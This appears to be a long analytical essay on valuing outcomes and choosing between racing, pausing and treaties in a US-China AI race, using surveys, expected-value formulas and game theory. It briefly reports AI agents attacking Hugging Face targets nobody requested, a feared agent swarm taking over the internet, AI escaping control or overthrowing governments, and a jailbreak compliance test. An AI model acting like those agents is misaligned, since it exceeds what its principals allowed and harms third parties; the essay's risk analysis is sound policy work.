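Where an outcome falls on the scale depends heavily on the size of that future. Consider a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, after which humanity recovers. If only the eight billion people alive today count, and each death is equally bad, this outcome has a value of 0.2. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that humanity could have at least $10^{16}$ more lives of normal length, over a million times the number alive today. If all those lives count equally, the same catastrophe has a value of 0.9999994.

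*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether people share Parfit's view. Respondents ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater. Anyone who chose the difference between 80% and 100% in effect gave the 80% catastrophe a value above 0.5.

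The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British respondents to one of five versions of the experiment, then repeated it with 855 Americans. The table shows how many thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater.

| Version | British respondents | American respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
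| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| The future is a utopia unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% |

More people agreed with Parfit in the zebra and sterilization versions, which draw attention away from immediate human deaths, although the American result for sterilization could be due to chance. Mentioning the future also increased agreement, and describing that future as wonderful increased agreement much more. In the basic version, 24 of the 28 respondents who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause agreed with Parfit. An official who surveys only such people will therefore get unusual values as well as unusual probabilities.

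In the basic version, the results leave out the 17% of British respondents who ranked the outcomes in some other order, because the researchers didn't ask them about the differences. The experiments also don't supply a number for the table, since values of 0.51 and 0.9999994 lead to the same answer.

A permanent tyranny could also have $10^{16}$ people living under it, and its harm grows with their number, as the loss from extinction does. Parfit's argument is therefore a strong reason to treat extinction as worse than a disaster from which humanity recovers, but it doesn't establish that extinction is worse than a permanent tyranny.

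### Avoiding existential catastrophe above all

Bostrom proposed that people who want to do the most good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This amounts to scoring every existential catastrophe 0 and every other outcome 1 on the scale.

Under the rule, the value of a rival victory can depend entirely on how "existential catastrophe" is defined. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) counts a global totalitarian regime that never ends as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. An official applying the rule must therefore treat a rival victory as no better than extinction if they expect it to produce such a regime, and as no worse than success if they expect a milder form of domination.

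The same paper gives a counterexample to the rule. Terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons, and a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%. But it would also make the future permanently more authoritarian and reduce its value by 5%. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the average value of the future if we avoid it, with $x$ for creating the world government and $b$ for doing nothing. If a catastrophe has a value of 0, the change in expected value is

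$$\Delta EV=(P_x-P_b)K_b+P_x(K_x-K_b)$$

The lower extinction risk contributes $0.01\times1$, and the worse future contributes $1\times(-0.05)$. The total is −0.04, so the world government does more harm than good, but someone following Bostrom's rule would choose it.

The rule would work if almost every future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. Bostrom suggested that many good-enough civilizations would improve until they reached the best path. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator could create almost any kind of society, and might learn what is morally good and not care, or avoid learning it. This is a convincing objection to using the rule for a rival victory, where most of the disagreement is about futures between the two extremes.

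Even without the rule, people have a reason to treat lasting tyranny as comparable to extinction. If nobody can ever remove the rulers, nobody can correct their mistakes or cruelty. But a tyranny that looks permanent might still end or become kinder, whereas extinction is irreversible. Gizmodo reports that Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, would choose permanent world rule by "actual literal Nazis" over a coin toss that could destroy everything of value. If the other side of the coin is success, this puts permanent Nazi rule above 0.5 on a scale where losing everything of value is 0 and success is 1.

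### How much risk longer and richer lives could justify

Values change greatly if we count only people who are alive now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this perspective and leaves future generations for later work. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it increases life expectancy if the risk $x$ that it immediately kills everyone satisfies

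$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

which means a risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These limits show when a gamble would raise average life expectancy, but that isn't enough to make it acceptable. Few people would swap 40 certain years for a 3% chance of 1,400. If a life four times as long were only twice as good, the limit would fall from 97% to 83%. Delay is also an option, and when Bostrom allows safety research to reduce the risk over time, the best delay is often a few years. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Haggstrom still finds the case for rushing "abhorrent". At 58, he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

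The comparison between 40 and 1,400 years is little help in deciding which country should build the AI. If China's AI worked and its medicine reached everyone, Americans would live just as long after a Chinese victory as after an American one, so a rival victory would have a value of 1 on lifespan alone. That value would fall to 0.03 only if the rival kept the medicine for itself forever. A comfortable disempowerment could also score close to 1 on lifespan alone, although its value is 0 under Bostrom's earlier rule.

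*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers wealth as well as health. In its first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. The expected loss from using AI for another year is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, compared with a gain of 10%.

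As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and each year of life becomes more valuable. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth

$$v(c)=\frac{g}{\delta}=\frac{10\%}{1\%}=10$$

times their consumption $c$, where $g$ is the growth rate and $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction. The total risk they should accept depends on how quickly money loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should continue for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher, and accept only 4%. But if the yearly risk is 2%, the expected cost starts at 12%, and the average American shouldn't use the AI at all.

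Someone with half the average American's consumption might reasonably disagree. If each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the last, a year of life is worth 2.5 times this person's yearly consumption. A yearly risk of 2% is then as bad as losing 5% of consumption each year, and the AI is worth using. Officials from richer and poorer countries could therefore answer the gamble question differently even if they agree about the dangers and share an attitude to risk.

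In Jones's second model, the whole extinction risk comes at the start. The highest acceptable risk is

$$\delta^*=1-\frac{U_0}{U_{AI}}$$

where $U_0$ is the value of a future without AI and $U_{AI}$ is its value if the AI works. This is the gamble question again, with life without AI as the certain option. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year.

| Benefit if the AI works | Each doubling adds about the same | Each doubling adds half as much as the last |
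|---|---|---|
| Consumption grows by 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% |
| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 57% | 29% |

Economists commonly assume that extra money loses value at least as quickly as in the last column. Under that assumption, even unlimited wealth justifies at most a 7% risk of extinction. If a rival victory would leave a country with ordinary growth, while its own success would bring unlimited wealth, an official who accepts a higher risk to avoid the rival victory must be worried about something besides money, such as health or freedom.

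Jones's calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Parfit would reject this, and Jones acknowledges that many people would too. Treating extinction as worse could lower the acceptable risk, but giving more weight to the future can also raise it. If consumption becomes unlimited and the value of additional consumption diminishes rapidly, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises it from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

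### How bad a Chinese victory would be

The strongest reason for Americans to give a Chinese victory a low value is that AI could make repression permanent. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for people to watch and punish other people, and that powerful AI could remove that limit. The company points to Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. It also warns that exports of such technology already help autocrats elsewhere silence their opponents.

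Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common jailbreaking method, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This evidence affects the probability of a catastrophe if China is ahead. The official shouldn't also use it to lower the value of a rival victory in which the AI works, because that would count the same danger twice.

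*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* argues for placing a higher value on such a future. The Chinese Communist Party represses people partly because it fears losing power. If AI made its overthrow impossible, and everybody knew it, the party might tolerate more protest and dissent. The essay also argues that today's persecution, though tragic, would be a small part of a future containing trillions of beings. It concedes that people would remain unfree in important ways.

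Security could remove one of rulers' reasons for repression, but rulers who can't be overthrown also don't need anyone's support, so they would have less reason to show restraint. The argument about trillions of beings has a similar weakness, because continued repression could affect all of them.

Some people go further and argue that a party determined to keep power would be especially careful not to lose it to an AI. That might be true, but it too concerns the probability of losing control. Keeping probabilities and values apart makes some of the opposed rankings easier to understand:

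- A common order puts an international project first, then an American victory, then a Chinese victory, with extinction far below.
- People who expect any superintelligence to kill everyone put American and Chinese victories level with extinction and want to halt development altogether.
- Critics attribute to accelerationists an order that puts winning by racing first and an international project below even extinction.

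The second group may have the same values as the first. If asked to assume that the AI works, they might also strongly prefer a Chinese victory to extinction. An accelerationist who really held the third order would have different values, because no forecast could justify ranking success under an international project below everyone's death.

The official can divide the remaining dispute about China into how likely permanent authoritarian rule is after a Chinese victory and how bad it would be. Let $t_r$ be that probability. With the values in the first table, the average value of a Chinese victory is

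$$V_r=0.8(1-t_r)+0.4\,t_r$$

This gives 0.5 if the chance of permanent authoritarian rule is 75%, and 0.7 if the chance is 25%. An American who expects the United States to remain free after winning should therefore accept an extinction risk of up to 50% in the first case and 30% in the second.

An official in Beijing can do the same calculation for an American victory. The official might ask whether the United States would use its power to keep China poor and weak forever, and how bad that would be.

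### Whether one's own side stays free

The assumption that the United States would remain free also needs a probability. In its 2026 survey of catastrophic risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how many of the world's ten largest economies would be rated authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index in 2040. Two already are, China and Russia. The other eight include the United States, Britain, India and Germany. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would turn authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

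The experts didn't give a figure for each country, but we can estimate one roughly. If each of the eight had an independent 12% chance of turning authoritarian, there would be a 25% chance that at least two did and a 6% chance that at least three did. These figures are close to both forecasts. The true chances surely differ between countries. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) has a chapter on the decline of democracy in the United States, with a section headed "The Most Dramatic Decline in American History".

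Let $t_o$ be the chance that a victory by one's own side leads to permanent authoritarian rule. Its average value is no longer 1 but

$$V_o=1\times(1-t_o)+0.4\,t_o$$

and the highest extinction risk worth accepting to replace a certain rival victory with it is $1-V_r/V_o$.

| Chance that an American victory ends in permanent authoritarian rule | Acceptable risk if the chance after a Chinese victory is 75% | Acceptable risk if it is 25% |
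|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 30% |
| 12% | 46% | 25% |
| 40% | 34% | 8% |

The 12% could be too high, because a country that is authoritarian in 2040 might become free again later. It could also be too low, because the forecast assumes rapid AI progress but not that the United States has won decisive power over the world. Such power would make abuse more tempting and harder to reverse. The official's answer changes only a little at 12%, but at 40%, someone who thinks a Chinese victory would probably be tolerable has little reason to risk extinction to prevent it.

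An international project needs the same check. To stop anyone from building dangerous AI in secret, it might have to control most of the world's computing power, and whoever ran the project could use that control to stay in charge. A project that gives several countries a veto should therefore get a higher value than one that puts a single council in command.

### Extinction at any probability

Putting the prevention of extinction before everything else, however small the probability of extinction, leads to absurd choices. Some people think we should follow this rule, and it seems natural for a loss that nobody can undo. But suppose a government must choose between a free and prosperous future with a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction and permanent tyranny with no chance of extinction. The rule requires it to choose tyranny. It would also require permanent misery for everybody if that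 were the only way to remove the one-in-a-billion chance.

The rule doesn't even consistently favor caution about AI. Ben thought that holding back would increase the chance of a catastrophe because the rival would be more careless. If he followed the rule, he would have to support racing whatever its effects on freedom or peace, even if he thought racing reduced the risk by only one in a billion. Nobody can estimate the risk so precisely, so his choice would depend on errors in his estimate.

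Counting the lives in a very large future can lead to nearly the same advice without the rule. If $10^{16}$ future lives are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. An official who accepts this calculation should rank extinction as far worse than any temporary disaster. But the calculation doesn't make extinction worse than permanent tyranny by the same margin, because tyranny could harm those future people too.

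Most people don't seem to follow the rule when they have to choose. Coleman and colleagues found that 63% of their American respondents agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's highest priority. But another American sample ranked it below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American said the chance of extinction this century would need to be 30% to deserve the highest priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40%. Their median estimates of that chance were 5% and 15%.

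These thresholds are easy to shift. In another experiment, the researchers first asked some respondents how high the risk of everyone in a city of a million people dying would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5% but didn't change how respondents divided resources between extinction and other problems. Answers to the gamble question could be just as unstable, so an official should also ask which policy people would choose and check whether that choice fits the value they gave.

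A person who refuses any risk of extinction to avoid a rival victory seems to value a rival victory at 1, the same as success. They probably don't mean that. The official can show them the table of coin tosses and ask whether they would accept a risk of extinction equal to the chance of ten heads in a row, then fifteen, then twenty. If they refuse a 1 in 1,024 chance (ten heads) but accept 1 in 32,768 (fifteen heads), their value for a rival victory is between 0.9990 and 0.99997.

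## Choosing between racing, holding back and seeking an agreement

With a probability and a value for every outcome $o$, an official can calculate the expected value of each action $a$:

$$EV(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,V(o)$$

The sum is short if we assume that someone will build transformative AI, and that it either causes an existential catastrophe, which has a value of 0, or works. Let $f$ be the chance that the official's own country is first in a race, $p$ the probability of a catastrophe and $V$ the value if the AI works. Then

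$$EV_{\text{race}}=f\,(1-p_{\text{own}})\,V_{\text{own}}+(1-f)(1-p_{\text{rival}})\,V_{\text{rival}}$$

$$EV_{\text{hold}}=(1-p_{\text{alone}})\,V_{\text{alone}}$$

$$EV_{\text{seek}}=s\,(1-p_{\text{joint}})\,V_{\text{joint}}+(1-s)\,EV_{\text{hold}}$$

The subscripts show who builds the AI. "Alone" means the rival builds it without competition, "joint" means an international project builds it, and $s$ is the chance that talks lead to such a project. In this version, the rival builds the AI alone if the talks fail.

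### A simulation from the American side

In 2024, a forum writer filled in these formulas for the United States. The writer was tired of conversations in which one person says that AI might disempower humanity, the other replies that China would then build it first, and neither gives a number. The simulation drew each input at random from a range, 100,000 times, and averaged the results. The ranges had these averages:

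| Who builds the AI | Risk of catastrophe | Value if it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| China, unhurried | 15% | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| An international project | 2% | 1 | 0.98 |

The last column is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe multiplied by the value. The writer gave China a higher risk because AI alignment seemed to get less attention there. The writer made it only twice as high, partly because the difficulty of the problem may matter more than anyone's effort.

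In the simulation, racing averaged 0.7543 and holding back 0.7217. A hand calculation gives nearly the same results, with 0.754 for racing if the United States wins 53% of the races and 0.7225 for holding back. The results are close because the simulation drew the inputs independently and only their averages affect the expected value.

The writer then tried two chances of persuading China to join an international project. At 10%, seeking an agreement scored 0.748, slightly worse than racing. At 20% it scored 0.774, and the writer reported 20% as enough. But the two actions are equally good at a chance between these, the break-even probability:

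$$s^*=\frac{EV_{\text{race}}-EV_{\text{hold}}}{EV_{\text{joint}}-EV_{\text{hold}}}=\frac{0.7543-0.7217}{0.98-0.7217}\approx13\%$$

This matters in the writer's story, where a sceptic finds 10% plausible but 20% too high. Someone who settles on 15% should seek an agreement. The break-even figure and the other recalculations below follow from the writer's inputs but aren't in the original post.

The 53% is a larger problem. The simulation puts China a year behind, but it drew the two countries' arrival dates independently, which is the mistake that pushes a rival's chance of winning towards 50%. This makes a large difference, although the writer noticed it and expected the difference to be slight.

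| Chance that the United States wins the race | Expected value of racing | Seek an agreement if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 53%, as in the simulation | 0.754 | 13% |
| 77%, from a lead of 9 months with a standard deviation of 12 | 0.806 | 32% |
| 100% | 0.855 | 52% |

Correcting the mistake therefore strengthens the case for racing, but other changes weaken it. In a footnote, the writer gives a personal p(doom) of about 55%, far above the risks in the model. Suppose this means a 60% risk after a race, whoever wins, and 45% if China builds AI unhurried. Even with the simulation's 53% chance of winning, racing falls to 0.35 and holding back to 0.47, so the United States should hold back. But if the risk is 55% in both cases, racing is slightly better, at 0.40 against 0.38. The same p(doom) can support either action, as it did for Ana and Ben.

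The averages also don't account for delay. The writer expected an international project to take about 20 years longer than a race. If an official values success 1.3% less for each year of delay, the project is no better than the simulated race, even if it is certain to happen.

### Holding back without giving up

In the simulation, a country that holds back leaves the race for good, which few people propose. *America First* discusses whether the United States could slow down on its own, since it is the only country that can produce a frontier model. Democracies also have a substantial lead in computing power, which Anthropic calls the most important ingredient for such models.

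Some safety measures would hardly slow anyone down. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the most discussed American bills require companies to do things like publish the rules their models follow. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that China has an extraordinary record of moving capital quickly when it sees a strategic opportunity. The two arguments are compatible, because a long pause might give China such an opportunity but a disclosure rule does not.

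A country can also pause, negotiate, and start again if the talks fail. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, recommends this for the United States in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argues that by pausing, the United States would buy time and show China that it is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

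If talks fail under this plan, the United States loses only part of its lead. The table is based on a US lead of 9 months, with a standard deviation of 12 months, and on the assumptions that China keeps developing AI during the talks and that the pause does not make AI safer.

| Lead lost if the talks fail | China's chance of being first afterwards | Seek an agreement if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|
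| 3 months | 31% | 9% |
| 6 months | 40% | 17% |
| 12 months | 60% | 31% |

Talks that cause a three-month delay are worth trying even if they will probably fail. A year of fruitless talks is almost as bad as leaving the race, for which the break-even was 32%. An official who proposes talks should therefore set a deadline and decide beforehand what would count as failure.

### When each side responds to the other

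Beijing faces the same kind of choice, although the analysis so far has treated China's behavior as an input. Swapping the countries in the table gives China a 23% chance of winning a race, so racing is worth 0.23 × 0.855 + 0.77 × 0.64 = 0.69, and holding back is worth 0.72. With these inputs, holding back is better for a country whenever its chance of winning is below 38%. Beijing may see an American victory as much worse than these values imply, but it isn't safe to assume that China will race whatever the United States does.

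People who want to race often describe the situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by building the AI whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither built it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, shows that this description is accurate only if the risk of catastrophe is low enough.

Let $W$ be what a country gains by building superintelligence first if the AI works. The other country loses the same amount. Let $D$ be what each country loses in a catastrophe, and $p$ the probability that the winner's AI causes one. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the possible gain and loss cancel out and each side expects $-pD$. A country that builds alone expects

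$$(1-p)W-pD$$

which is above zero only if

$$p<\frac{W}{W+D}$$

If a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worthwhile only when the risk is below 20%. If it is nine times as bad, the limit is 10%. An official can find this limit with the gamble question, using a world in which nobody builds superintelligence as the certain option.

The next table shows one country's expected payoffs when $W$ is 10 and $D$ is 40.

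| The other country | Our country | Payoff if the risk is 10% | Payoff if the risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Holds back | Builds | 5 | −5 |
| Builds | Holds back | −13 | −19 |
| Builds | Builds | −4 | −12 |

With a 10% risk, each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 30% risk, each country prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to build if the other builds. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a rabbit if they doubt each other. Two countries that trust each other will both hold back, and neither gains by breaking the agreement.

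The amount of trust they need depends on the risk. Let $t$ be the probability that the other country holds back. Comparing the expected payoffs of the two actions shows that holding back is better if

$$t>\frac{(1-p)W}{pD}$$

When $D$ is four times $W$ and the risk of catastrophe is 30%, a country needs to be 58% sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. If the risk is 50%, it needs to be only 25% sure.

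The post quotes Hunter Ash, who thinks that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for AI. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear AI think that building a superintelligence amounts to using it. If a rival secretly builds one that works, it is too late to retaliate, so Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless p(doom) is "well north of 50%". In the post's model, the limit is that high only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be at most as bad as winning would be good.

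The post adds that fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a country building alone has nobody to lose to. That is correct, but the fear does raise the amount of trust a country needs. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the required trust rises from 58% to 74%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from two assumptions used to argue for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments care most about their own survival. If both are true, an AI that escaped control could defeat its owner's army too, and whoever controlled a superintelligence could overthrow their own government. A rival with nuclear weapons might also attack the data centers before the project is finished. They call this a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

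In their example of the payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then better if

$$10t>2t+1\times(1-t)$$

so a country needs to be only 11% sure of the other. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the 11% depends on making mutual restraint ten times as good as a race, which they don't estimate from evidence. Their case that inspections are feasible is firmer. Training a superintelligence would probably need enormous data centers that are hard to hide, although they concede that spreading the training over many sites, or needing fewer chips, would make cheating easier.

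A government might race even if it accepts that AI could kill everyone. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it should build. A treaty would change that choice if it brought the chance that China builds superintelligence below 10%.

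#### If the race itself adds danger

The stag hunt above uses the same $p$ whether one country builds or both do. Suppose instead that the risk is $p_1$ with one builder and $p_2$ with two, because competitors skip safety tests. Holding back is then better even against a country that builds, provided that

$$(p_2-p_1)\,D>(1-p_1)\,W$$

With $D$ at four times $W$ and a 30% risk from one builder, this happens when two builders bring the risk above 47.5%, which they easily could. If the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, and each AI has an independent 30% chance of doing so, the total risk is $1-0.7^2$, or 51%. Each country should then hold back whatever the other does, so they don't need a treaty.

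However, a race that adds danger doesn't always make restraint easier. If the risk of catastrophe is 15% when one country builds and 40% when both do, each country wants to build alone but would rather give way than race. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each government gains by convincing the other that it will never stop, and both may succeed.

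The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If Washington thinks it is 30% and Beijing thinks it is 10%, Beijing will build even if it is sure Washington won't, so Washington can't trust Beijing to hold back. Evidence about the danger could then help secure an agreement more than inspectors could. A leader's private hopes also matter. One commenter on the post pointed out that rapid progress in AI could save a decision-maker from dying of old age, which would make $W$ very large for that person.

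War is another response that the simulation leaves out. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that a growing American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and might lead it to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development. If such a war would halve the value of the future and the chance of winning is 77%, racing loses its advantage over holding back once it makes war 21 percentage points more likely.

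### What to tell the person who decides

It is more useful for a minister to know how far each input would have to move to change the recommendation than to know that racing scores 0.81 and holding back 0.72. The minister can then ask advisers whether the true figure might be past that point. The table uses the simulation's inputs with two different chances of winning.

| Input | Value used | Hold back if the US wins 53% of races and the input is | Hold back if the US wins 77% of races and the input is |
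|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if the United States wins a race | 10% | above 16% | above 21% |
| Risk if China wins a race | 20% | above 28% | above 65% |
| Risk if China builds unhurried | 15% | below 11% | below 5% |
| Value of an unhurried Chinese victory | 0.85 | above 0.89 | above 0.95 |

Each row changes one input and keeps the rest fixed, which makes the recommendation look more secure than it is. In the last column, neither a 15% risk from an American victory nor a 9% risk from unhurried Chinese development changes the answer by itself, but the two together do. If one adviser's view would change several inputs at once, the official should recalculate the whole table using that view.

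Some inputs are worth investigating before the government decides. The maximum value of a piece of information is the expected value of choosing after learning it, minus the expected value of choosing now. Suppose the United States has a 77% chance of winning a race, and talks have a 20% chance of producing an agreement. Racing then has the highest expected value, at 0.806. Seeking an agreement has an expected value of 0.774 if failed talks mean leaving the race.

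Now suppose the 20% is an average of two cases. There is a 25% chance that Beijing seriously wants an agreement, in which case talks would succeed 68% of the time. Otherwise they would succeed 4% of the time. If the government could find out first, it would seek an agreement if Beijing were serious, which is worth 0.898, and race if not. The average value would then be 0.829, a gain of 0.023. The next table compares that gain with three others, each calculated separately with invented ranges.

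| What the government could learn | Possible answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Beijing seriously wants an agreement | Yes (25% likely) or no | 0.023 |
| The risk if China builds unhurried | 5% or 25%, equally likely | 0.018 |
| The risk if the United States wins a race | 2% or 18%, equally likely | 0.013 |
| The risk if China wins a race | 10% or 30%, equally likely | 0 |

The last item has as wide a range as the item worth 0.018, but it is worth nothing because the United States should race whether the answer is 10% or 30%. Finding out about Beijing is worth as much as cutting the risk of catastrophe after an American victory from 10% to 7%. Real inquiries are worth less than these figures because their answers are less reliable, but the order shows which question to investigate first.

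Asking Beijing directly is one way to learn what it wants. Before a US-China dialogue on AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, wrote that nobody should expect a treaty but that it would be foolish not to explore the opportunity. It wanted the two governments to share their concerns about losing control of AI and start discussing how to moderate the pace of its development.

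### Amodei's plan to slow down

Dario Amodei's essay from that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposes a mixture of holding back and seeking an agreement. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. The second is that in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents pursued targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

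The plan has three steps. First, AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-level access. Anthropic has committed to do this whether or not others follow. Then, with help from their governments, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei says the steps needn't happen strictly in this order, and he doesn't want to halt the training of new models.

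Amodei argues that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Now, he believes, "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. But as Bauschard reports, he also says in the essay that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China. The latest estimate of that lead is nine months, so by that rule, democracies can't get the extra year or two by slowing down unilaterally. They would have to lengthen their lead, for example with tighter export controls, or persuade China to slow down too.

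Even nine months is more than they can safely spend, because the lead is uncertain. The table below shows how much a slowdown would have to reduce the risk from an American victory to be worthwhile. It assumes that China keeps racing at the same speed, and it uses the simulation's values for each country's victory. The third column starts from the simulation's risks of 10% for the United States and 20% for China. The last column starts from 25% for the United States, which is Amodei's estimate of the chance that things go very badly, and an invented 35% for China.

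| The United States slows by | China's chance of being first | American risk must fall from 10% to | American risk must fall from 25% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 23% | – | – |
| 3 months | 31% | 7% | 23% |
| 6 months | 40% | 3.5% | 19% |
| 9 months | 50% | No reduction is enough | 14% |

Someone who puts the initial risk of catastrophe at 10% should give up only a few months of the lead, and only for work that removes a good part of the risk. Someone who puts it at 25% could reasonably give up the whole lead if nine months of safety work would nearly halve the risk. The rule that a country can slow down by the length of its lead therefore allows too much delay for the first person but is about right for the second. If both countries slow down equally, the lead doesn't change, so any reduction in risk is a gain.

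Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what people do, and so rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice". He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

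Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in place throughout. These delays fit within the lead, and based on the table, they could be worth it even if China does not do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the United States has other ways to restrain China, so it can take reasonable precautions.

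Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. If it takes many years, no plausible lead is long enough, and an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Asking each of them how far the risk would fall after 3, 12 and 60 months of extra safety work would reveal most of their disagreement.

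Bauschard has a different complaint, that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes it would obey the Chinese government. This is partly unfair. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would also risk misalignment, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they avoided it. The formula for racing treats a rival the same way, counting $V_{\text{rival}}$ only when the AI works. Bauschard has a stronger point in asking how a lead in AI models would become military domination, which also takes factories, energy and minerals. An official who thinks such a lead often wouldn't bring domination should raise $V_{\text{rival}}$.

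### The case for racing

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential argument for racing, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length. He argues that if both governments take AI seriously enough to fear it, they will also see that economic and military predominance is at stake. A country that falls months behind might stay behind forever. Either side could break a treaty and rush to superintelligence, so he thinks any agreement would be extremely unstable and the chance of getting a good enough one is slim.

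In the formulas, this means a low $s$ and a large gain from being first. The argument is strong if the risk of catastrophe is around 10%. Racing then beats an agreement that has less than a 32% chance of working, and two governments that think a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good are in a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 30%, the same two governments would each want to keep a treaty they expected the other to keep. Aschenbrenner would then need to show that neither can be 58% sure of the other, or 74% sure if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. His point about how easily a country could break out of a treaty and the evidence on inspections both bear on how sure they can be.

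His argument is also weaker against a short attempt at talks than against a permanent promise to hold back. If a few months can decide everything, giving them up is a serious loss. But the two countries can negotiate while both continue to build, so neither loses any lead it has if the talks fail.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent values a Chinese victory less than almost anyone else does. If China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", he said in September, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026). Taken literally, this gives every Chinese victory a value of 0. Racing is then worth 0.77 × 0.855 = 0.66, and leaving the race without an agreement is worth 0, so an agreement would need a 67% chance of succeeding to justify leaving. If failed talks shortened the lead by only six months, the required chance would fall to 31%. An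 agreement that was certain to hold would be worth 0.98, more than racing even on Bessent's values.

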